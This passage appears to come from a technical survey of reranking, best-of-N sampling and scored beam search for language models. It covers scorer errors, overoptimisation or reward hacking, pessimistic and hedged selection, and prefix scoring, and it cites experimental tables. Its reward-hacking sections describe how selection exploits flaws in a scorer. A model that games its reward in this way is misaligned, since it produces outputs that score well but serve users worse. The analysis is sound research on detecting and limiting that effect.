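If 5% of the base model's outputs have the attribute, a pool of N independent samples contains at least one such output with probability 1 − 0.95^N, which is 0.56 for 16 samples and 0.96 for 64. Reaching a probability of 95% takes 59 samples at a base rate of 5%, 299 at 1%, and almost 3,000 at 0.1%. A better prompt that raises the base rate from 1% to 5% therefore reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about five.

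These figures assume that the scorer makes no errors. If it instead passes 90% of the texts that have the attribute and 2% of those that don't, 4.5% of the base model's outputs pass correctly and 1.9% pass by mistake, so only 70% of the passing texts have the attribute. If the system returns a random passing text, or a random failing one when nothing passes, its success rate is 46% with 16 samples and 69% with 64, and more samples cannot raise it above 70%.

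Success reaches a ceiling like this when outputs the scorer wrongly passes get the same scores as those it rightly passes. The outcome is worse if the wrongly passed outputs get the highest scores, because success then falls as the pool grows.

### Sampled pools and beam-search pools

Beam search is the standard way to look for high-probability outputs. At each step it extends a fixed number of unfinished texts, keeps the most probable extensions, and discards the rest. The finished texts form a convenient pool, but they are not random samples from the base model. Each appears once, however probable it is, so resampling them with weights exp(−βE) does not approximate the tilted distribution. Weighting each by p(y)·exp(−βE) gives that distribution restricted to the pool, which still leaves out everything the search discarded.

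*A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking* (Vassertail and Levy, 2022) measured the gain from reranking a small pool of this kind. A copy of a translation model was fine-tuned to predict BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, and then used to choose among five beam-search candidates. The usual baseline picks the candidate with the highest average log-probability per token. In the table below, the hybrid combines this average with the trained score, and the last column shows the BLEU from always picking the best of the five.

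| Translation | Baseline | Trained score | Hybrid | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 28.23 | 28.51 | 28.69 | 32.93 |
| English to Arabic | 14.56 | 14.71 | 14.75 | 17.71 |
| English to Russian | 17.92 | 17.91 | 18.09 | 21.25 |
| Romanian to English | 33.48 | 33.96 | 34.06 | 37.50 |

The hybrid captured between 5% and 14% of the available gain, so the scorer was the bottleneck even with five candidates. The scorer had no more parameters than the translation model and was trained on no extra text. Earlier studies reported larger gains with rerankers built on large pretrained models, and Vassertail and Levy suspect that the extra data and parameters account for much of the difference.

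With a good scorer, a pool's best candidates matter more than its average one. In *EEL*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared pools of French-to-English translations using a learned estimate of translation quality. In a 12-candidate beam, a random member scored 0.629 and the best member 0.687. In a 50-candidate beam, they scored 0.618 and 0.706. A lattice with far more candidates had the lowest score for a random member, 0.605, and the highest for the best member, 0.743.

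### Scoring every path in a lattice

Each node in a lattice is a token, and each path from start to end is a complete output. A few hundred nodes can encode thousands of outputs, because every choice between two wordings can double the number of paths. Scoring each output separately would lose this efficiency. Singhal and colleagues avoid this by requiring an output's score to be a sum or average of one number per token, where each number may depend only on the prompt and the text up to that token.

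A program can then find the best path by dynamic programming. It visits each node once, however many paths run through it, and only after visiting all the nodes that lead to it. At each node it keeps only the best-scoring path so far and adds the node's own number to that path's total. At the end it divides each remaining total by the path's length and takes the highest result.

A token's score depends on the words before it, but several histories can lead to the same node in a lattice. EEL picks one history per node at random and computes all the scores in a single pass of the scoring network. A more thorough version repeats this with eight random choices and keeps the best result. In the French-to-English test, the methods compared as follows.

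| Method | Score of chosen output | Scoring time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random path | 0.605 | 0.05 s |
| Best of 32 random paths | 0.716 | 0.70 s |
| EEL, one pass | 0.695 | 0.09 s |
| EEL, eight passes | 0.720 | 0.25 s |
| Every path scored separately | 0.743 | 17.95 s |

Eight passes recover 83% of the gain from scoring every path and run about 70 times faster. Building the lattice takes another 4.1 seconds either way, so the whole job is five times faster.

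When Singhal and colleagues judged the chosen outputs with the original quality metric instead of their trained score, the lattice scored higher than a reranked 50-candidate beam on English to Russian (0.593 against 0.562) but lower on French to English (0.674 against 0.689) and English to German (0.545 against 0.576).

Restricting the scorer to a sum over tokens also lowered translation quality by about 0.02 on the quality metric, compared with an unrestricted scorer. The restriction rules out the bidirectional classifiers that work best on complete texts. Singhal and colleagues did not test attributes such as formality. A lattice is most useful when one prompt has thousands of similar candidates and the scorer is slow.

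### Why a better score can mean a worse text

Adding candidates to the pool can improve the energy of the chosen output and never worsens it. However, the quality that the energy is meant to measure may stop improving or decline, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

Random errors in the score are not enough to make true quality fall as the number of samples, N, grows. Suppose that true quality and the scorer's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 samples scores 2.5 above the mean, but half of that comes from the scorer's error, so its true quality is only 1.25 above the mean. Selecting with a perfect scorer would raise this to 1.77. Even with the imperfect scorer, expected true quality rises with every increase in N. It can fall only if the errors are larger or more frequent among the highest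 scores, for instance because the scorer overrates some rare kind of text.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first careful measurements. People were too expensive to consult at that scale, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and the team used 90,000 of them to train smaller scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then applied best-of-N with the small scorers and measured the gold reward of the chosen texts. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

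```
gold reward = d · (a − b·d)
```

where a and b depend on the scorer. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base model's level at twice that d, which is four times the divergence. For best-of-N that is a long way off. If the peak comes at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, the gold reward gets back to its starting level only at 16 nats, or about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with N = 60,000.

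Larger scorers and more training data both gave higher peaks, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger base model gained less from reranking and peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. Gold reward also rose and then fell during fine-tuning by reinforcement learning against the same scorers. Fine-tuning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a given gold reward, though its peak was higher when the two methods were compared at equal scores from the small scorer. A builder therefore cannot apply a safe KL limit from one method to the other.

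Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, their upper limit on the gain in true reward is

```
gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min[ K, ln(1 + 2pM) ] )
```

Here σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of responses in the training data that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof treats the reward of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution, so comparing two responses gives no information about similar ones. Real scorers do generalise to similar responses, but the formula's shape fitted experiments well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

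Since the divergence of best-of-N is close to ln N − 1, the pool can usefully grow in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The returns are poor, though, since going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit by about 11% if p is near 1. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the gain inevitably plateaus, but whether it declines depends on the scorer. They also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and scorer keeps the gain from collapsing at any K.

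### Coverage and pessimism

Huang and colleagues asked how much any selection rule could achieve with a flawed reward model. They measured the flaw as ε², the reward model's average squared error on the base model's own samples. They measured how well the base model covers good responses with the coverage coefficient C, which for a target distribution π* is the average of π*(y)/p(y) over outputs drawn from π*. A lower C means better coverage. If the target is the base model's outputs restricted to an attribute that 5% of them have, the ratio is always 20, so C = 20.

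Up to constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the target's average true reward by at most

```
R · C / N  +  √( N · ε² )
```

where R is the range of the reward. The first term is the risk that the pool contains nothing good, and it shrinks as N grows. The second comes from the scorer's mistakes. Best-of-N can make a rare output up to N times as common, so it can also make a rare mistake N times as common. The best N balances the two terms, and the remaining shortfall then scales as ε^(2/3). No method can guarantee better than a shortfall proportional to ε·√C. Making the scorer ten times as accurate therefore improves this guarantee for best-of-N by a factor of 4.6, when the ideal is 10.

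Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each output a weight that rises linearly with its reward instead of exponentially:

```
new probability = p(y) · max( 0, (r(y) − λ) / κ )
```

The builder chooses κ, and the program sets the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1 over the pool. It then goes through the samples, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first accepted. For the four replies with κ = 0.5, the cutoff is −1.55, and the probabilities of A to D are 0, 0.33, 0.465 and 0.205. D's weight is 1.3 times C's. Under the exponential tilt at β = 5, this ratio would be 12, so a mistake in D's score would do much more damage. For any fixed κ, the guarantee holds however large N becomes.

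The experiments compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-N on school maths problems (GSM8K), maths and chemistry questions from MMLU, and harder maths problems (MATH). The base model was Phi-3-Mini, and the four reward models had 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. Each cell shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-N.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
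|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 on the other two, so only the gap for OASST on GSM8K is clear. The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues tuned κ but fixed best-of-N at 8,192 samples, where overoptimisation is likely. They suspect the gaps are small because answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal in that case. The choice of reward model mattered much more than the choice of method.

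### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues look for the point where true reward peaks, which they call the hacking threshold. Their main theorem covers best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson and similar families in which a stronger setting shifts probability steadily towards higher scores. They conclude that as the setting increases, the average true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They describe the rise and fall as inevitable, although their theorem also allows the other three cases.

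The theorem as stated is also too broad, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose outputs are good if their score is below the median or between the 99.9th and 99.999th percentiles, and all others are bad. Best-of-N then returns a good output 50% of the time at N = 1, 1% at N = 10, 90% at N = 10,000 and almost never at N = 1,000,000, so its success rate has two turning points. It would be enough to add the condition that true quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. Real scorers may often satisfy this, but a builder should test a wide range of N and not stop at the first drop in quality.

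A system can avoid the decline by using a smaller N, or by keeping N the same and resampling with a lower β. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging. Their program HedgeTune takes a set of outputs that each have the scorer's rating and a trusted rating, and solves for the setting where the average trusted rating stops rising.

A controlled test used 60,000 responses to one prompt and a score that was correct except in the top 5%, where true quality fell as the score rose. Resampling with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onwards. Further tests used 44-million-parameter scorers trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. When true reward had a peak, tuning found it. When a scorer was always at odds with the gold model, the best setting was β = 0, which ignores the scorer.

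### Average reward or win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute that best-of-N is suboptimal. They differ from Huang and colleagues, whose paper Adam Block also co-wrote, over what a system should maximise. Huang and colleagues use the average true reward, but most reward models are trained on comparisons, which don't show how much better one text is than another. Sriraman and Block use the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen output beats a fresh output from the base model. They measure the scorer's error, e, as the share of random pairs that it ranks wrongly, with ties counting half.

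In these terms, the shortfall of best-of-N has one part that grows as N·e·log(1/e) and another that measures how much of the target about N samples cannot reach. With a well-chosen N, the worst-case shortfall is provably within a logarithmic factor of the best any method can achieve. The result differs from the earlier one because a few rare texts with extreme rewards can dominate an average but hardly affect a win rate.

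Best-of-N still overoptimises when N is too large, so one proposal is to draw N samples and return a random one from the best N/M. With N = 64 and M = 16, the rule picks randomly among the top four. Increasing N while holding M fixed makes the selection more precise but no more extreme, so the guarantee does not get worse. In some constructed cases, InferenceTimePessimism has a much lower win rate than this rule.

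Neither theory gives a value of N for a real system. If a scorer misranks a quarter of random pairs, the first part of Sriraman and Block's bound, ignoring its unknown constant, already exceeds 1 at N = 3. A win rate cannot fall by more than 1, so the bound is then uninformative. The choice of measure still matters in practice. Win rate suits a writing assistant, where users compare drafts. It is a poor measure for toxicity, because a system could win 95% of comparisons by being slightly more pleasant and lose the other 5% by producing abusive text.

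### Penalising unfamiliar text

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) propose a third approach in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it restrains all departures from the base model, even those the scorer is likely to judge correctly. They instead lower the scores of individual responses. They train a small network on typical responses from the base model to predict the reward model's internal representation of a text. The network's prediction error should be larger on unusual text, where the reward model is also less reliable, so they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward.

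The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and OASST as the reward model, with up to 512 samples. The small network was trained only on GSM8K questions. The table gives percentage accuracy, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
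| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The first row shows directly that reranking can do serious harm. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, almost none of the answers selected from a pool of 512 were correct. The penalty reduced the decline on every test. But on two of the three tests, ignoring the reward model worked better than using it, so the reward model was close to useless on those tasks, and the results are weaker evidence about what the penalty adds to a good one.

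Some of the gain may also come from format. In the example Yu and colleagues analyse, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the text lacked the required answer line. Preferring typical text helps when typical answers are mostly right. It could backfire for attribute control, because the small network may score an output as unusual for having an attribute that only 5% of outputs have. Training that network on outputs that have the attribute might avoid the problem, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

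### Reranking only when it is needed

If reranking can hurt, a system might skip it when the first draft is probably fine. The nearest evidence comes from reranking the worked examples in a prompt that show a model its task, rather than reranking complete outputs. In *When Reranking Hurts*, Dabod, Cohen and Stanovsky (2026) retrieved 100 possible examples and chose five, with or without reranking. They first let the model answer without reranking, and reranked the examples only if the model's perplexity on its own answer was above a threshold.

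Across eight models, selective reranking saved 21% of the tokens in translation and 54% in language-understanding tasks. It scored 38.4 BLEU in translation and 80.8% accuracy in language understanding, about the same as always reranking (38.3 and 80.7%) and higher than never reranking (37.1 and 79.9%). When the model was already confident, reranking sometimes replaced examples that had exactly the right format with ones that only shared the topic.

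The same gate might work for a pool of outputs, but perplexity measures the model's confidence, and a model can assign high confidence to rude text. The energy of the first draft is a more natural signal for an attribute. The system scores each draft as it is generated and returns the first one that passes a threshold. If 5% of drafts have the attribute and the scorer is reliable, a limit of 64 drafts gives a 96% chance of success, the same as a full pool of 64, but needs only 19 drafts on average. This method also avoids favouring the most extreme scores, because it treats all passing drafts as equally good.

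### Choosing N with a second judge

A builder cannot detect overoptimisation from the energy function's own scores, because the energy of the chosen output keeps improving even as its quality falls. Detecting it requires a second judge, such as human raters or a stronger model that is too slow for everyday use. A judge model should have different training data from the scorer, or it may share the scorer's mistakes and give rising scores to outputs that users would find worse.

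One large pool per prompt is enough to test every smaller N. The builder takes a few hundred prompts that played no part in training, draws perhaps 512 outputs for each, and sorts them from highest energy to lowest. The output in position i is the best of n randomly chosen members with probability

```
C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(512, n)
```

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the judge's ratings by these probabilities gives the expected quality of best-of-n for that prompt. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind because it is much less noisy than drawing a fresh pool for each n. It also shows where to spend the judge's time. For n = 64, the 40 outputs with the lowest energy carry more than 99% of the weight, so the judge can skip most of the rest.

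Averaging over prompts gives a curve of judged quality against n. With 300 prompts and a pass rate near 80%, each value on the curve has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, although differences between two values of n on the same prompts are usually more precise. A one-point gain from N = 32 to N = 64 is probably not worth acting on, and the sensible choice is the smallest N whose quality is indistinguishable from the peak. The same ratings can be used to compare values of β for resampling, or of M for choosing among the top scores. The chosen setting should then be checked on a second set of prompts, because picking the highest point on a noisy curve overstates its quality.

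An average can hide prompts on which reranking makes the output worse. Huang and colleagues warn that the best N may vary by prompt and be impossible to know in advance, but the builder can at least plot a separate curve for each topic, language or reply length. If the curve for one group falls from the start, the best N for that group is 1 until the scorer improves.

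## Scoring partial outputs inside a beam search

Generating a pool of complete outputs uses as many tokens on a draft that turns rude in its first sentence as on the best draft. A beam search can drop the rude draft after that sentence and use the remaining tokens on better openings, but it has to score unfinished text to do so.

Ordinary beam search ranks unfinished texts, or prefixes, by total log-probability alone. With a beam width of 5 and a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens, it extends five prefixes into 250,480 candidates at each step and keeps the best five.

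Beam search prunes prefixes permanently, and most of the harm happens early. Hargreaves, Vlachos and Emerson (2021), in *Incremental Beam Manipulation for Natural Language Generation*, tested a model that writes restaurant descriptions from structured data, using a beam width of 3. The final beam contained one of the human-written reference descriptions in only 60 of 547 cases. In more than half of the cases, the search had pruned every prefix of a reference within six steps. Matching a reference word for word is a strict standard, since other descriptions may be just as good. But a reranker that only sees the final beam cannot recover outputs the search pruned early.

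### Letting the energy choose the survivors

Beam search can use the energy to rank partial outputs. The search then needs three settings: the beam width B, the number of continuations N drawn from each prefix, and the block length L, the number of tokens generated between scorings.

```
kept = [ the prompt with an empty output ]
repeat until every kept text has ended:
    draw N continuations of L tokens from each kept text
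        (in the first round, draw B·N from the prompt)
    compute the energy of every extended text
    keep the B texts with the lowest energy
return the finished text with the lowest energy
```

A shorter block lets the program abandon bad text sooner but gives the scorer less text to judge. With B = 1, the program picks the best of N blocks, adds it to the text and repeats, which is blockwise best-of-N. If L equals the length of the whole output, there is only one round, and the procedure becomes exhaustive reranking.

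Sampling from the base model already accounts for its probabilities, so the search can rank candidates by energy alone, as with a sampled pool. A search that tried every token in the vocabulary, as ordinary beam search does, would have to rank by log p − βE to avoid filling the beam with low-energy nonsense.

### RankGen: one round or seven

In *RANKGEN*, Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches using the same scorer. It has 1.2 billion parameters and converts the prompt and a continuation into a vector each, and the dot product of the two vectors is the reward. They trained it to pick out the real continuation of a passage from other parts of the same document and from model-written continuations. The training continuations ran from 10 to 128 words, so they included short pieces of text.

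Outputs were 128 tokens long, so the setting N = 20, B = 1, L = 128 reranks 20 complete samples. The table compares it with the best setting tested, N = 10, B = 2, L = 20. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing (higher is better), and the scores are averaged over four base models and two kinds of text.

| | N = 20, B = 1, L = 128 | N = 10, B = 2, L = 20 |
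|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | 7 (the last has 8 tokens) |
| Tokens generated | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Scorer calls | 20 | 140 |
| MAUVE | 83.4 | 85.0 |
| Time per output | 2.5 s | 5.9 s |

An ordinary sample took 0.8 seconds and scored 77.3, so exhaustive reranking achieved about four-fifths of the beam search's gain in less than half the time. The extra scorer calls explain little of the difference in time, because scoring a text took only 1% to 10% as long as generating it. Beam search is slower mainly because each round has to finish before the next can start, whereas a computer can generate 20 complete samples in parallel.

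The beam's advantage over exhaustive reranking also depended on the text, averaging 2.8 MAUVE points on Wikipedia but only 0.5 on books. The largest gain, 5 points, came with GPT-2 medium on Wikipedia, the combination Krishna and colleagues used to tune B, N and L. For the two GPT-2 models on books, exhaustive reranking of samples from the model's full distribution scored 79.0, while the beam, which drew from a truncated distribution, scored 76.2 and 77.0. How the program samples candidates can therefore matter as much as when it scores them.

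English teachers and writers preferred text from the beam search to ordinary samples in 74.5% of comparisons. Krishna and colleagues did not ask them to compare it with text from exhaustive reranking, so the only evidence that beam search is better than reranking is from MAUVE.

### When the pool wins and when the beam wins

Suppose a model answers a complaint with one of two openings. Opening P is a stock phrase that always leads to a routine reply. Opening Q discusses what went wrong, and the rest of the reply contains either a sincere apology or blame for the customer.

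```
prompt
├── P (probability 0.5)
│     └── routine reply         energy 0.8
└── Q (probability 0.5)
      ├── apology (0.25)        energy −1
      └── blame   (0.75)        energy 2
```

The average energy is 0.8 after P and 1.25 after Q, so a beam of width 1 that ranks prefixes by average energy keeps P and returns the routine reply. One sample in eight is the apology, so a pool of 20 samples contains it with probability 1 − 0.875^20, or 93%. The prefix scores are accurate, but average energy is the wrong quantity to predict here because it doesn't show the small chance of an excellent ending.

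Averaging exp(−E) instead of E gives more weight to the excellent ending. At β = 1 the averages are 0.45 for P and 0.78 for Q, so the beam would keep Q. Averaging exp(−E) also gives the correct next-token odds for the tilted distribution.

Beam search does better than choosing the best of a pool of complete outputs when a good output requires many independent, unlikely events. Suppose all six sentences of a reply must be formal, and the base model writes a formal sentence 10% of the time, whatever came before. Only one reply in a million is formal throughout. A pool of 20 replies has a 1 in 50,000 chance of containing one, and the best reply in it usually has just two formal sentences.

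A beam with B = 1, N = 20 and one sentence per block generates the same number of tokens. At each step it finds a formal sentence with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, so all six sentences are formal 46% of the time. This works because the energy builds up sentence by sentence, and a scorer can check each sentence as soon as it is written.

The same mechanism makes the beam select much more strongly. Choosing the best of 20 complete outputs can make an output at most 20 times as probable and move the distribution at most 2.0 nats from the base model. Choosing the best of 20 blocks seven times can make an output up to 20^7, or 1.3 billion, times as probable and move the distribution up to 14.3 nats. The beam can therefore exploit a weakness in the scorer far more for the same number of tokens.

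### Text that has no ending yet

A scorer trained on complete texts may do badly on prefixes. Hargreaves and colleagues give the example of two openings. One names a restaurant and starts to say where it is, and the other starts to say there is something family-friendly. A scorer that checks for missing information would penalise both, although either could still lead to a complete description.

Their solution is to finish each candidate before scoring it. The base model completes every prefix by repeatedly taking its most probable next token, the scorer ranks the completed texts, and the search keeps the prefixes of the better ones. Using the scorer only to identify the worst quarter of the beam, and ranking the rest by the base model's probability, worked better than using the scorer for the full order. Applying the scorer at only some steps also worked better than applying it at every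 step.

On restaurant descriptions, this improved BLEU by 1.93 points over ordinary beam search and by 1.04 over reranking the final beam. On a second dataset, it gained 5.82 points over ordinary beam search but was no better than reranking the final beam. The method lets a builder use a scorer of complete texts inside a beam search, but it takes a lot of compute because each scoring requires a full completion. One completion also gives a poor estimate of a prefix's score when the prefix can end in very different ways. For example, Opening Q above would nearly always lead to the blaming reply if the program took the most probable ending.

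An option that takes less compute is to apply the ordinary scorer to the prefix and hope that the result predicts the score of the finished text. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 50 prompts, using a small reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness. The correlation between the prefix's score and the final text's score rose steadily from block to block. Some of that rise is automatic, because a later prefix contains more of the final text. The early scores, which the search uses to choose which openings to keep, are the least reliable.

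### Survivors become near-copies

A beam of width 2 usually loses one of its two alternatives quickly. With N = 10, the program generates 10 candidates from each parent and keeps 2 of the 20. Even if it chose at random, both survivors would come from the same parent with probability 9/19, or 47%, and after seven rounds the two remaining texts would have a 98% chance of sharing at least their first block. A scorer that gives one parent's candidates higher scores speeds this up.

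The final choice is then between two versions of the same reply, which limits what a second scorer can add. A builder can require survivors to have different parents, or run several narrow beams separately. Separate beams guarantee that their openings stay different, but each beam gets a smaller share of the token budget.

### Selecting the scorer's mistakes

Picking the highest of several noisy scores favours candidates that the scorer overrates, and a beam search does this in every round. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model a single round with n candidates. One is correct and has true quality higher than the others by a gap Δ, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The best score among the n − 1 wrong candidates exceeds their average by about σ·√(2 ln(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest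 pool in which the correct candidate still tends to come out on top:

```
n_max = 1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) )
```

In the experiments, the beam search kept k prefixes and drew k continuations from each, so n = k² and the widest useful beam is the square root of n_max, rounded down. This width is 1 for Δ/σ = 1, 2 for Δ/σ = 2, 4 for Δ/σ = 2.33, and 9 for Δ/σ = 3. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider search.

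They tested widths of 1 to 4 on 5,975 reasoning questions in ten subjects, with one reasoning step per block. The two scorers were the model's own perplexity (lower is better) and a process reward model, which is trained to judge individual reasoning steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
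| | Step scorer | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| | Step scorer | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| | Step scorer | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

The scorers clearly differ, but the losses with perplexity are less certain. The standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, so the drops of 5.4 and 3.9 points could be partly chance. With the step scorer, all three models did best at width 4, the widest beam tested, so the experiment did not find the width beyond which a good scorer stops helping.

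Dalal and colleagues' model does not support their interpretation of n_max as the point beyond which search does worse than a single sample. With one correct candidate among n, a random pick is right 1/n of the time, and picking the highest score always does better. The correct candidate becomes harder to find in a larger pool only because they assume there is still just one. If a fixed share of the candidates were correct, this kind of noise would never make a larger pool worse. They also did not measure Δ and σ for either scorer, so their results agree with the formula for n_max but do not test it.

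The losses more likely come from a systematic error in perplexity as a measure of quality. Repetitive or glib text can be very predictable, and a wider search finds more of it. Krishna and colleagues saw the same problem without a beam, when choosing among 20 complete samples by the base model's perplexity lowered MAUVE from 77.3 to 65.2.

Two of the checks that Dalal and colleagues suggest are useful whatever the cause: comparing width 2 with width 1 on a small set of labelled prompts before trying anything wider, and recording the gap between the two best scores in each round. With perplexity as the scorer, 44% of 2,770 selections on biology questions had a gap below 0.1, and in one case the search rejected a correct path by 0.009. Small gaps are harmless if the candidates are nearly identical, so it helps to read a few of the pairs.

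### Exact scores can still need an enormous beam

Training the prefix scorer better cannot fix every beam search failure. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives cases in which the prefix score is exactly right for the tilted distribution, but beam search fails unless the beam is exponentially wide.

In one of their examples, each output has H tokens, each 0 or 1, and the base model chooses every token by a fair coin toss. An output that starts with 1 gets a reward of 1/2. An output that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its entire second half is zeros, and 0 otherwise. With H = 20 and β = 12.5, the weights exp(βr) are about 262,144 for a reward of 1, about 512 for a reward of 1/2, and 1 for a reward of 0.

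The value of a prefix is the average weight of its completions under the base model. A prefix of up to ten tokens has a value of 512 if it starts with 1. If it starts with 0, the second half is all zeros with probability 1/1,024, so its value is 262,144/1,024 plus about 1, or 257. Every prefix that starts with 1 therefore scores higher than every prefix that starts with 0. Since 512 ten-token prefixes start with 1, a beam of width 512 or less discards all the others by the tenth token and always ends with a reward of 1/2. At H = 40, the beam would have to be wider than 524,288 to keep any prefix that starts with 0.

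Sampling does better with the same values. A program that draws each token in proportion to the value of the resulting prefix picks 0 as its first token a third of the time, and from there it almost always reaches the reward of 1. Its average reward is 0.67. A beam only ranks the prefixes, so it always chooses the others over a prefix with half their value.

If the score were instead the reward of the best possible completion, prefixes that start with 0 would score 1 and the others 1/2, so a beam of width one would find the best output. Beam search needs this kind of score, but it is hard to learn because sampled completions estimate an average much better than a maximum. Raising β brings the two closer together. In the example, prefixes that start with 0 score higher than the others once β exceeds 13.9. But almost all of their value then comes from one completion in 1,024, which a scorer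 trained on a few hundred samples per prefix would probably miss.

These are worst cases, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search can do better than sampling on other problems. The score should therefore suit the search method. A score that estimates an average of exp(−βE) suits sampling, but using it to rank prefixes can discard the best output even when every estimate is perfect.

### Sampling with backtracking

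In sampling, small errors in the values add up over a long output. If the value is 10% too high for every prefix ending in a particular token, the program picks that token slightly too often at every step. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in such a case the distance from the correct distribution grows with the square root of the output's length.

Their remedy, called VGB, lets the program delete tokens as well as add them. Let V(s) be the estimated value of prefix s. From s, the program chooses among these moves:

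```
add token a:            weight p(a|s) · V(s followed by a)
delete the last token:  weight V(s)
```

The walk also stays where it is half of the time, which makes the process settle down. Errors in V cancel because each link between two prefixes has the same weight in both directions once all the weights at s are multiplied by p(s), the base model's probability of reaching s. The weight for moving from s to the longer prefix sa becomes p(sa)·V(sa), and so does the weight for deleting the last token of sa. In the long run, the walk therefore visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its links.

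A complete output y has only one link, to the prefix one token shorter, and that link has weight p(y)·V(y). If V is the true exp(−βE) on complete outputs, the walk visits them in exactly the proportions of the tilted distribution, even if the prefix values are wrong. The walk enters an overrated prefix more often, but the same excess value also makes it more likely to turn back from there.

This method requires a longer search. When the estimated values are within a constant factor of the true ones, the number of steps needed to reach a reliable sample grows roughly as H³, where H is the number of tokens in the output. A refinement reduces this to H². For 128 tokens, H² is 16,384, compared with 128 steps for ordinary generation. Generating blocks of tokens makes H much smaller, because it then counts blocks, but the program needs extra draws to sample each block with the right probability.

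The experiments are small. On strings of balanced brackets, no setting of blockwise best-of-N or blockwise rejection beat VGB on both accuracy and variety at a similar number of model queries. On a code-writing task with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, VGB matched the correct distribution of output lengths better than plain sampling, with an error of 70 against 92, and produced about the same share of distinct outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues did not test politeness, toxicity or similar attributes. VGB is promising when a builder needs the right distribution, but it is probably too slow when a single good reply is enough.

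### A judge model as the scorer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used a language model as the scorer in both kinds of search. This judge received the question, a list of grading criteria and either a complete or an unfinished answer. For an unfinished answer, it estimated the chance that the final answer would be good. They tested two frozen models and two judges on 200 science and 200 medical questions, and a larger model graded the final answers.

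Their beam search drew four continuations per prefix, each ending at a line break, and only the beam width varied. Each cell below gives the score with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, then the score with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Frozen model and subject | One sample | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 36.5 | 37.6 / 41.5 | 40.2 / 44.7 | 46.3 / 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 26.4 | 30.7 / 38.1 | 36.4 / 46.4 | 44.9 / 52.3 |
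| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 55.1 | 40.5 / 45.7 | 45.4 / 49.1 | 51.0 / 54.8 |
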